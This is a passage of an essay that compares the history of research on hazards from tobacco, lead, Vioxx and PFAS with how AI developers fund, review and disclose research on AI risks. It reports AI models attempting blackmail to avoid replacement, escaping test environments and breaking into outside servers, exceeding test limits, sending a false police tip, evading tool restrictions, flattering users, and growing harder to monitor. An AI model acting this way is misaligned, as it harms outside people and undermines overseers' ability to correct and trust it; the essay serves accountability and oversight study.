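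The companies announced the plan in January 1954 in an advertisement in 448 newspapers. Frontline's *A Frank Statement* reproduces the text, which 14 companies and trade groups signed. The signers said there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer. They also accepted the public's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". A new Tobacco Industry Research Committee would run the research, led by a respected scientist and advised by a board with no stake in the industry. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* records that Hill & Knowlton ran the committee from one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building.

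Some executives may have believed the statement. A lawyer for the industry later recalled that many of them expected the evidence on cancer to prove wrong. But in 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. A British American Tobacco scientist toured laboratories in the United States and Canada in 1958 and reported that all but one of the people he met believed smoking caused the disease. Yet in 1957 a Philip Morris executive told tobacco growers that there was "not one shred of conclusive evidence" for the link. As late as 1998, a Reynolds scientist testified that nobody had scientifically established that smoking by itself causes disease. Outsiders could compare the companies' private and public views only after lawsuits and leaks released their internal documents.

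### Funding distraction

The research committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, spent much of its money on topics that had little to do with cigarettes. Clarence Cook Little, its scientific director, testified in 1960 that the committee had done no studies of tobacco smoke, because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. He was applying a more extreme form of Kehoe's rule, treating the lack of proof as a reason not to look for it. In a 1989 survey of scientists with council grants, only one in six said that their work had anything to do with smoking and health.

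Bero reports in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that from 1966 the industry's lawyers made many of the council's funding decisions. Between 1972 and 1991, the council gave at least $14.6 million to "special projects" that bypassed its usual review. Law firms also paid for studies of whether genes, stress or a low-protein diet might explain diseases that others blamed on smoking. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) draws on leaked documents from the manufacturer Brown & Williamson and concludes that scientific merit played little part in the choice of projects.

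In 1988 three tobacco companies founded another body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, when second-hand smoke was becoming their main worry. Outside scientists reviewed most of its projects, and 70% of these dealt with indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. The companies' executives chose the remaining projects themselves, and almost two-thirds of those concerned second-hand smoke. Most of them measured how much smoke people breathed rather than whether it made people ill.

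Much of this work may have been sound. Bero reports no consistent link between industry funding and poor methods, but there were exceptions, including one of the center's studies, in which congressional investigators found fabricated data. Funding had a clearer effect on authors' conclusions. Bero and a colleague examined 106 review articles on second-hand smoke. Of the factors they tested, including the quality of the article, only ties to the tobacco industry predicted whether the author called the smoke harmless.

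Scientists disagreed about whether to take tobacco money, and *Science* interviewed many on both sides for *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate*. Some argued that grants without conditions supported good work, especially by young researchers who could not get federal money. Critics replied that even independent work helped the industry claim that the science remained unsettled. Both could be right, since a biologist with a council grant might make a real discovery about cell growth while the council advertised the grant as proof of its concern for smokers.

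AI companies also pay for university research. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry. It reported that more than half of the AI researchers whose funding could be traced at four leading universities had taken money from large technology companies. Its data were collected before ChatGPT, and it did not show that the money had changed anyone's findings. In March 2025, OpenAI promised $50 million in grants, computing power and access to its models to a group of 15 institutions, including Harvard, MIT and Oxford. Many of the projects were about using AI in medicine, teaching or libraries. Such projects take researchers' time away from studying AI's hazards, but an AI company would want to promote them even if it had nothing to hide.

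Unlike the tobacco council, AI developers also fund a good deal of work on hazards. Anthropic, for example, backed the Alignment Project, a fund the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 for research on keeping AI systems under human control. The institute is a public body and runs the fund, so the company's lawyers do not choose the projects.

Outside researchers depend on AI developers for things other than money, which is the closer parallel with Kehoe's laboratory. According to Stanford University's AI Index, companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024. Few universities can afford the computing power to train such models, so most academics study models that companies have already trained. Developers also decide when to retire their models, and outsiders cannot repeat an experiment on a closed model after it is retired. Records of how people use the models are even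 harder to obtain. In September 2025, OpenAI's economists and their academic colleagues published a study of about 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations, which no independent group could have done without the company's help.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend safe harbours that would protect outside evaluators from legal action or loss of access when they test a model in good faith. This would remove one way for developers to control research on their models, but it would not give outsiders data that only the developer holds.

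### Reviewing results before publication

The Ethyl Corporation wrote its veto into a contract, but tobacco companies could often control research because they owned the laboratories. In 1970 Philip Morris bought a laboratory in Germany, and its American executives decided which of the laboratory's results to release. Bero reports that they did not publish the studies showing that smoke from the burning end of a cigarette was more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. At Reynolds, the chemist Alan Rodgman noted in 1962 that much of his department's data remained unpublished because it concerned cancer-causing compounds or material the company might patent.

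His second reason is legitimate, which makes publication review hard for outsiders to judge. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had begun holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. Current and former staff told the newspaper that the laboratory had become reluctant to publish work that might help competitors or make Google's models look worse than theirs. The company replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year. Most firms keep valuable methods secret, but holding back papers to protect trade secrets can also delay bad news about safety.

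The reports about OpenAI's economic research are more troubling because economic findings rarely reveal trade secrets. In December 2025 *Wired*, citing four people close to the company, reported that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish work on the economic harm AI might do. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for OpenAI. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal memo that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them. A spokesman said the company had appointed a chief economist and widened the team's work. The report did not establish that OpenAI had suppressed a particular finding, but it suggested that some of the researchers no longer felt free to follow the evidence.

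However, AI developers publish far more unfavourable results about their own products than any tobacco company did. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its o3 model gave false information in about a third of its answers on a test about public figures, roughly twice the rate of an older model. A month later, Anthropic described a fictional scenario in which Claude Opus 4 could stop an engineer from replacing it by threatening to reveal his affair. In one version, the model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in August (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers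 in dispute over AI risks*).

A cigarette company with similar disclosure habits would have published Teague's review in its annual report. Still, these disclosures harm AI developers less than they would have harmed a tobacco company. Customers who read that a model is dangerously good at something also learn that it is capable, whereas carcinogens don't make cigarettes more appealing to buyers. Findings that a product harms people who use it as intended, or puts many of them out of work, would be a harder test of AI developers' openness.

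### Attacking critics

Hill advised the cigarette companies against personal attacks in 1953, but the industry later made them. Landman and Glantz (2009) describe a campaign between 1988 and 1998 against Stanton Glantz himself, a prominent tobacco researcher. Working through other groups, the companies used advertisements and lawsuits against him and tried to get Congress to cut off his National Cancer Institute funding. Landman and Glantz argue that such attacks can also discourage other scientists from entering the field.

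There is less evidence of anything comparable in AI. In autumn 2025, several non-profits that had criticised OpenAI said its lawyers had served them with subpoenas (legal demands for documents) as part of its court case with Elon Musk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the lawyers wanted his private messages about a California AI bill. Jason Kwon of OpenAI replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in the case and that OpenAI had reason to ask who was funding its critics. The groups were campaigners rather than scientists with damaging results, but a demand for private messages can intimidate both.

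A dispute in October 2026 was more closely related to research. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, the group investigating the Hugging Face break-in, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) and Chan both report that OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. The company denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

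The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish leaks, particularly after a security incident. If Korbak's account is correct, however, the case shows a weakness in outside investigations. Even if the company had no veto like Ethyl's over the report, METR could learn less than it needed because employees would be afraid to talk to it. The three researchers feared that the company's statements about their dismissal had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

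### Demanding ever more proof

A tobacco lobbyist explained in 1972 that for nearly twenty years the industry's strategy had been to create doubt about the charge that smoking harmed health without denying it, while calling for more research as the only way to settle the matter. Calls for research are hard to oppose because more could always be learned. A group of leading epidemiologists had already answered this argument in 1959, when they remarked that waiting for "the last possible piece of evidence" before assessing any of it would be a new practice in science (quoted in *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*).

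The companies later tried to change what counted as evidence. According to *The Science for Profit Model*, they promoted standards under which regulators would ignore any study that found a relative risk of two or less. Relative risk compares how often a disease occurs in exposed and unexposed people, so a value of two means exposure doubles the risk. For second-hand smoke, the relative risk is about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease. If 100 in every 1,000 unexposed people developed heart disease, about 130 in every 1,000 exposed people would. Under the proposed standards, regulators would have ignored the evidence for those 30 extra cases, however many people researchers studied.

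Critics who demand strict standards of evidence are sometimes sincere. Small relative risks can more easily come from other factors, such as worse diets among people who live with smokers. Bero acknowledges that some of the industry's criticisms of an EPA report on second-hand smoke were valid and that the agency improved the report in response, though the volume of comments probably also delayed it. A sincere critic should be able to say in advance what result would be enough. The tobacco companies kept calling the evidence insufficient for more than four decades. A 1998 settlement with American states dissolved the companies' research bodies, and *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* notes that in 2006 a court banned the companies from re-creating them.

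In AI, people demand more proof mainly in arguments over legislation, where opponents of new rules often call the evidence of serious risk speculative. Some of that evidence is speculative, and Bommasani and colleagues accept that experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. They argue that lawmakers should also consider simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries, rather than wait to observe the harm.

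Developers have reversed Kehoe's rule for some hazards. Anthropic, for example, tightened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 without waiting for proof of danger. In their safety frameworks, developers apply this reasoning mostly to sudden disasters such as biological attacks. For slower harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, they generally keep a product on sale until someone demonstrates damage, and they own most of the usage records a researcher would need to demonstrate it.

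## How people outside the firms found the hazards

Concentrated tetraethyl lead killed five workers at Bayway in five days, so its danger was obvious without a study. Most of the other hazards caused harm more slowly. People outside the companies had to look for them, and sometimes found one while studying something else.

### Asking patients what they smoked

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis could explain some of the increase, but probably not all. The publicly funded Medical Research Council asked the statistician Austin Bradford Hill and the physician Richard Doll to look for a cause. Doll at first suspected road tar or car exhaust.

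From 1948, their interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in 20 London hospitals. For each one, they also questioned a patient of the same sex and about the same age who was in hospital with a different disease. Doll and Hill published the results in the *British Medical Journal* in September 1950. Only two of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men in the other group. The odds of being a smoker were therefore about 14 times as high among the men with cancer:

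(647 ÷ 2) ÷ (622 ÷ 27) ≈ 14

An estimate based on two non-smokers is imprecise, but the amounts people smoked also supported a link between smoking and lung cancer. About 26% of the men with lung cancer smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the men without it.

The interviewers usually knew which patients were thought to have lung cancer, so they might have questioned those patients harder about smoking. Doll and Hill checked for this by looking at patients whom doctors had wrongly suspected of having lung cancer. The interviewers had interviewed them as cancer cases too, but these patients' smoking habits resembled those of the comparison group.

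Ernst Wynder, a medical student in St Louis, and Evarts Graham, a surgeon who smoked heavily, had published a similar American study four months earlier. Only 1.3% of the 605 men with lung cancer in their study were non-smokers, compared with 14.6% of male hospital patients without the disease.

Each study took about two years and needed nothing from the cigarette companies, because the researchers could find patients in hospitals and the patients knew roughly how much they had smoked. But the method could work only after millions of people had smoked for decades. It also relied on memory, which the industry could criticise. In 1951 Doll and Hill therefore asked British doctors about their smoking and then tracked deaths among the about 40,000 who replied. By 1954, lung cancer had killed 36 of the men, all of them smokers.

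### Lead in seawater and in children's teeth

Clair Patterson estimated the Earth's age at about 4.5 billion years by analysing lead in meteorites. Lead from the air kept contaminating his samples, so he built an exceptionally clean laboratory at the California Institute of Technology. He then used the same methods on seawater and found much more lead near the surface than in deep water, which suggested that most of it had arrived recently.

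In his 1965 paper, *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man*, Patterson estimated that the average American carried about 100 times as much lead as a person naturally would. Robert Kehoe had claimed that some lead in the body was natural, and Patterson replied that Kehoe had compared contaminated people with other contaminated people. Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal and thought it naive, but recommended publishing it. In 1969, Patterson and two colleagues reported that lead in Greenland's ice had risen more than 200-fold since ancient times, most steeply after 1940.

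Patterson later said that representatives of the Ethyl Corporation had visited him and offered to fund research that would suit them. The American Petroleum Institute had helped pay for the ocean work that led to his discovery, presumably because nobody expected a study of the ocean to produce findings about petrol. It later ended its support, as did the Public Health Service. In 1971 the National Research Council left him off its panel on lead in the air. He could continue because he had other grants and a university post.

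Patterson had shown that people carried far too much lead, but not that it harmed them. Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and child psychiatrist then at Harvard, looked for harm in children who seemed healthy. Blood tests mostly show recent exposure, but teeth store lead for years, so Needleman collected milk teeth from 2,335 young schoolchildren in two towns near Boston. In 1979 he reported that 58 children with high lead levels had an average IQ of 102.1, compared with 106.6 for 100 children with low levels. Teachers who did not know the children's lead levels also rated those with more lead as more distractible and disorganised.

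No parent or doctor could have noticed a loss of four or five IQ points from lead in one child, since healthy children differ by much more than that. The effect was visible only in averages. It was also easier to dispute than a death, because poorer families tended to be exposed to more lead and their children might have scored lower for other reasons.

Claire Ernhart, a psychologist who received research money from the lead industry, argued that Needleman had not adjusted enough for such differences. In 1983 an expert panel convened by the EPA rejected his results and some of hers. He reanalysed the data, and the agency accepted his conclusions in 1986. After he agreed to testify against the former owners of a Utah lead mill, Ernhart and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, examined his data for the defence and accused him of scientific misconduct. Inquiries into the accusation lasted years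 and did not find him guilty, though he corrected a slightly inaccurate graph. An EPA scientist who reran the analysis with the children's ages included got almost the same result.

The philosopher Clark Glymour thought Ernhart and Scarr were wrong about the methods but knew of no evidence that they were insincere. Even if their criticism was sincere, a scientist without a secure job might well have dropped the subject because of it. Needleman's study came 57 years after Clark's letter to the Public Health Service, and by then the EPA had begun to limit lead in petrol. The study mainly influenced the stricter limits of the 1980s.

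### Recalculating a company's drug trial

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 as gentler on the stomach than older drugs. A company trial called VIGOR, published in November 2000, gave 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems, but 20 patients on it had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. The published article left out three of the 20 heart attacks, although the FDA had received reports of them.

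Merck suggested that naproxen had protected the heart, as aspirin does. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not rule this out. But naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to explain the difference, while aspirin prevents fewer than half.

The FDA put its data from the trial online in February 2001. That August, Debabrata Mukherjee, Steven Nissen and Eric Topol of the Cleveland Clinic used them to calculate that patients on Vioxx had 2.4 times the risk of a serious clot-related event, such as a heart attack or stroke. They didn't need new patients or Merck's permission, because American law had already required the company to give its results to the FDA.

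Merck kept selling Vioxx for another three years, then withdrew it in September 2004 after a trial testing whether it prevented bowel polyps. Patients taking Vioxx in the trial had 46 cardiovascular events, while those taking a placebo had 26. David Graham, a safety officer at the FDA, had meanwhile studied the records of 1.4 million members of a California health plan. He told the Senate that his superiors had pressed him to soften his conclusions. In 2005 he and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

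About 20 million Americans had taken Vioxx, so this works out at between four and seven extra cases per 1,000 users. A doctor with 50 patients on the drug would probably have seen none, and could not have told a heart attack it caused from any other. Individual doctors did identify the harm from thalidomide, because it caused deformities they hardly ever saw otherwise.

### Employees who took evidence with them

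Jeffrey Wigand, the head of research at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson, lost his job in 1993. He later said that the company knew nicotine was addictive and that its lawyers edited scientific records. Cigarette companies had promised the public honest research in 1954. Wigand had signed a confidentiality agreement, and CBS held back an interview with him for months because it feared that Brown & Williamson would sue. The company sued Wigand, and its investigators compiled a dossier of some 500 pages on his private life. CBS broadcast the full interview in February 1996.

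Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, left in 2021 with thousands of pages of internal documents, which she gave to *The Wall Street Journal* and the US financial regulator. The documents included research on teenagers who used Instagram. A slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

The slide overstated what Instagram's researchers had measured. They had asked girls who already felt bad about their bodies whether Instagram made the feeling better or worse. About a third said worse, roughly a fifth said better, and the rest noticed no difference. The researchers had no comparison group of girls who did not use Instagram, and people are often mistaken about why they feel unhappy. Meta also pointed out that some of the work involved only 40 teenagers. The studies gave the company reason to investigate further, though they could not show how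 much harm Instagram had caused.

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned to Instagram as a consultant, helped run a much larger survey in 2021. Among users aged 13 to 15, 13% said they had received an unwanted sexual advance on the app in the past seven days. Meta's published figures measured how often people viewed posts that broke its rules, so they missed many of these experiences. Béjar sent the findings to Mark Zuckerberg in October 2021 and testified to the Senate two years later. The survey did not measure lasting harm either, but most parents would object without proof of it.

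### What made these discoveries possible

Cigarettes, lead and Vioxx all left evidence that outsiders could collect without the manufacturers. They could find sick people in hospitals, lead in ice and teeth, and heart attacks in insurance records. Instagram left less evidence of this kind, which is one reason researchers still argue about its effects. PFAS left plenty of traces in people's blood, but they cause no distinctive disease, so much of the evidence of harm emerged only through a lawsuit.

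The researchers also had to know who had been exposed. Smokers could say how much they smoked and doctors recorded prescriptions, but hardly anyone knows how much lead they have breathed. Needleman therefore measured the lead in children's teeth to estimate their past exposure.

Most of these people did not depend on the industry for their income, which mattered because those who did could lose it. Patterson lost grants but kept his post, while Wigand, who had earned about $300,000 a year, ended up teaching in a high school.

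These methods can detect harm only after it has happened, usually to a great many people. That would seriously limit their use for frontier AI if the worst risk is a sudden disaster, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to design. There would be no earlier victims to count, so outsiders would need to test the model itself.

### Outside testers

METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, is one of several independent groups that evaluate models before or after release. It says it doesn't accept payment from developers for this work, although they have given it free access and computing credits. Other groups do take payment. Dave and colleagues note that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when they take payment from the developers they assess or sell them other services. The AI Evaluator Forum has proposed minimum conditions for independent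 testing, which cover access to models, payment that depends on the results, and when an evaluator should step aside.

The access that AI firms give outside evaluators varies a great deal. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025, and said this limited what it could conclude. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR eight weeks, with the possibility of more, to read transcripts and question staff about incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems.

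The arrangement led to a discovery before METR had begun its work. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in July and reported three break-ins. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth break-in there, dating from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Auditors of company accounts often have the same effect, since people check their records more carefully when an outsider is about to read them.

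The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a public tester, says it has studied more than 30 frontier systems. Its staff depend on developers for access to the systems but not for pay.

Testing can also cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI published a report on 4 August. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and could resume most of its work only around the end of September. For those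 two months, the British public had less independent information about the AI abilities that most worried the institute.

### Users, journalists and incident databases

Hundreds of millions of people use AI models and can spot some faults quickly. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed foolish or dangerous plans. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. It admitted that its formal tests had not measured flattery, although some testers had felt something was slightly off.

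Users caught this fault because they could see it in their own conversations. They would have had little chance of noticing a fault that affected four users in 1,000, or that made people slightly worse at their jobs over several years. Only the developer can compare millions of conversations, and even the developer rarely knows what happened to the users afterwards.

Journalists can connect individual cases and protect their sources. In August 2025 Reuters obtained an internal Meta document with a passage that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passage. The story, like those based on Haugen's documents, depended on someone getting the evidence out of the company.

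Incident databases collect such cases so that researchers can look for patterns. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, relies mainly on news reports. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 incidents from it for 2024, 56% more than the year before. The increase is hard to interpret because journalists had become more interested in AI, many more people were using it, and nobody knows how many incidents went unreported. Drug regulators have a similar problem with voluntary reports of side effects, but they can at least compare those reports with prescription records, as Graham did. Laws that require developers to report serious incidents could provide some of the missing data.

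Dave and colleagues point out that regulators can't directly observe a model's abilities or its users' satisfaction, so they act on public test scores, incident reports and news coverage.

### What AI company staff may report

Staff at AI companies see unreleased models, failed tests and arguments over whether to launch, but for years they had reasons to keep quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the condition after the report. The following month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter arguing that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because they mostly protect people who report crimes and many of the risks that worried the signatories came from legal activity.

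California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly addresses this. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no other law. The largest developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel and tell anyone who uses it what they are doing about the report.

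The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it leaves out contractors and engineers in other departments who notice a problem. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee with a survey like Béjar's would probably not qualify. Staff may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. The list does not include newspapers or outside investigators such as METR, which Tomek Korbak spoke to before OpenAI dismissed him.

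A 2019 European Union directive forbids employers to retaliate against people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Since August 2026 it has explicitly covered the AI Act. The directive protects contractors as well as employees and, in some circumstances, people who go to the press. However, it protects them only if they are reporting a breach of the law, a limitation criticized in the open letter.

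### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing whether Claude Haiku 4.5 could invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for information about an unsolved murder. The model submitted a message that falsely suggested it had seen someone matching the suspect's description, although the page gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms.

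Anthropic found the message in its own logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after the test, and the company told the police after another nine days. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had known nothing about the tip, but found it in their records, marked as spam, when they looked. They called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable".

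The police had the false tip, but even a detective who read it would have had no reason to suspect an AI model, since people send false tips too. Only Anthropic could connect the tip to the test. Similarly, a cardiologist could see a heart attack but not that Vioxx had caused it. Researchers could eventually match Vioxx patients to their prescriptions, but no outsider holds comparable records of what AI agents do on the internet.

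Anthropic made the case public two days after it told the police. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions to reach paid data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified the agencies and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. It was far more open about these incidents than DuPont was about its rat studies.

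Still, the public knows only what Anthropic chose to say about these events. It described the real-world impact as "minimal" and did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These reasons are sensible, but readers cannot check the company's judgement. Outsiders also cannot tell whether other developers have had fewer such incidents or have not looked for or reported them.

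### Models that stay inside the company

Most of these channels don't cover a model that its developer uses only internally. It has no customers to complain about it, and information about it reaches journalists and incident databases only if someone discloses it. Outside testers can examine it if the developer invites them. Even within the company, few people may know it well, because companies restrict access to their most valuable models.

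People outside the company may never see some of the effects. If an internal model wrote subtly flawed safety research, or put a weakness into the code used to train its successor, the traces would be in the company's own files. Outsiders might see the consequences much later, in another model, and be unable to trace them to their source.

Internal models with internet access can affect outsiders, as the break-in of January 2026 showed. The break-in involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and the company that built the test had connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found the break-in about seven months later, after it had released the finished model to the public.

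This leaves the developer's own monitoring as the main way to catch problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic system that blocks a model when it tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gains internet access, then alerts a person. The company also searched records of recent tests of unreleased models. It found that models had taken advantage of configuration mistakes in several test environments, but it found no resulting break-ins to outside systems.

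Such monitoring often uses one AI model to read another's actions and the notes it writes while planning them. It works less well if a model can do more of its planning without writing it down, or behaves differently when it might be observed. In May 2026, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 interviews with experts to consider how advances in AI might weaken oversight. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some of them faster than UK AISI had expected.

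UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) bases its finding on the institute's own tests of models before their release, rather than on the developers' word. It does not conclude that monitoring has stopped working. But a developer that relies on monitoring for an internal model has few other ways to discover a problem that monitoring misses, because the people outside the firm who might have noticed it have never used the model.

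## What lawsuits brought to light

The public learned of DuPont's rat studies, and of much else that hazardous industries knew privately, through lawsuits. The studies existed only in the company's files, so outsiders could not have found them by testing river water or questioning patients.

### From complaint to public document

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff says what the defendant did wrong and what harm followed. The defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss the case. If the judge refuses, the case moves to discovery, where each side must hand over relevant internal documents and lawyers can question the other side's employees under oath. American rules give plaintiffs unusually broad powers to demand whole categories of documents without knowing exactly what is in them.

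The public does not automatically see the evidence a lawsuit uncovers. Companies usually ask for a protective order, which lets the plaintiff's lawyers read confidential documents but not share them. A company can also withhold its private communications with its lawyers, unless it used them to further a crime or fraud. Documents that a jury sees generally become public, but most cases settle before trial, and the plaintiff's lawyers must then often return or destroy what they have collected.

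### The tobacco archive

For forty years, smokers who sued cigarette companies almost always lost. Jurors tended to think that smokers had accepted the risk, and the companies spent so much on each case that many plaintiffs ran out of money. In August 1994 the state of Minnesota and a health insurer, Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota, tried another approach by accusing the companies of fraud and suing for the cost of treating smokers. The companies could not argue that the state had accepted the risk of smoking, and they could not easily outspend it.

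The companies handed over about 35 million pages. The judge also made them surrender the indexes their own lawyers used, without which the state might never have found the important documents. He then ruled that the companies had misused legal privilege and ordered them to release some 39,000 documents they had withheld. Litigation in these years made public a 1974 presentation to the directors of R. J. Reynolds, which described people aged 14 to 24 as "tomorrow's cigarette business".

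Minnesota settled with the tobacco companies in May 1998, after a trial of about 15 weeks and just before the jury was due to deliberate. The companies agreed to pay the state $6.1 billion over 25 years. A jury verdict probably would not have given the public access to the documents, but the settlement required the companies to keep them open to the public for ten years at two depositories, one in Minneapolis and one near Guildford, England.

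Six months later, the four largest manufacturers signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 other states. They promised to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to keep paying for as long as they sell cigarettes. The amount could fall if they lost customers to manufacturers that had not signed, so the states passed laws making those manufacturers set money aside too. The agreement required the companies to put their documents online, and the University of California, San Francisco, later built a permanent archive from them. *Open Doorway to Truth* (Hurt et al., 2009) puts the total released under the two settlements at about 70 million pages. Historians have used the documents to show what the companies privately believed when they published the Frank Statement in 1954.

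A company can always say that a memo in an archive was one employee's opinion. In 1999 the US Department of Justice brought its own case against the tobacco companies under a law against organised crime, and both sides argued over the documents in a nine-month trial. In August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler concluded in an opinion of more than 1,600 pages that the companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" for 50 years about disease, addiction, "light" cigarettes and their marketing to the young.

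Kessler had limited power to act on these findings. The government wanted the companies to give up $280 billion in past profits, but an appeals court ruled that the law allowed only measures to prevent future wrongdoing. Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections, but they fought over the wording for so long that the first ones did not appear in newspapers and on television until November 2017, eleven years after her decision.

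### The Tennant farm and the C8 Science Panel

Wilbur Tennant raised cattle near Parkersburg, West Virginia, beside a landfill where DuPont dumped waste from its Teflon plant. His cows were wasting away, and more than 150 of them died. In 1998 he called Robert Bilott, a lawyer in Cincinnati who usually defended chemical companies but whose grandmother had lived nearby. Bilott sued DuPont the following year. A team of vets chosen by DuPont and the EPA blamed the deaths on poor care of the herd.

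In 2000 Bilott found a mention of PFOA in a letter DuPont had sent to the EPA. He asked for everything the company had on the compound, DuPont refused, and a court ordered it to comply. DuPont then sent dozens of boxes containing more than 110,000 pages, including many of the papers that Gaber and colleagues later analysed.

DuPont settled with the Tennants in 2001 for an undisclosed sum. Bilott had already sent the EPA and other agencies a 972-page letter that March, including exhibits from the boxes. DuPont had asked a federal court to stop him sharing the material with the government, but the court refused. The EPA later penalised the company for what it had failed to report.

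The documents showed that DuPont had worried about PFOA, but not whether it had made the neighbours ill. Bilott brought a second case on behalf of some 70,000 people whose drinking water contained it. In an unusual settlement reached in 2004, the two sides jointly chose three epidemiologists to investigate, and DuPont paid for whatever research they thought necessary. If they found a "probable link" between PFOA and a disease, meaning that a connection among these residents was more likely than not, DuPont could no longer deny in court that PFOA could cause it. If they found no link, the residents gave up their right to sue over that disease.

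About 69,000 people gave blood and answered questions about their health, in return for $400 each. Their typical PFOA level was roughly seven times the national one. This was far better evidence than anything an injured farmer could have paid for. In 2011 and 2012 the C8 Science Panel (C8 was DuPont's name for PFOA) reported probable links with six conditions:

- kidney cancer
- testicular cancer
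- thyroid disease
- ulcerative colitis
- high cholesterol
- high blood pressure in pregnancy

It found none with many others, including diabetes and stroke.

The arrangement avoided the problem Wagner described, in which a victim needs research that only the manufacturer can do. It worked because neither side knew what the panel would find and both had agreed to accept the answer. But it was slow, and Tennant died of cancer in 2009, before the panel reported. DuPont and Chemours, which DuPont had spun off with much of its PFAS business, settled about 3,500 claims for $671 million in 2017, after residents had won several trials.

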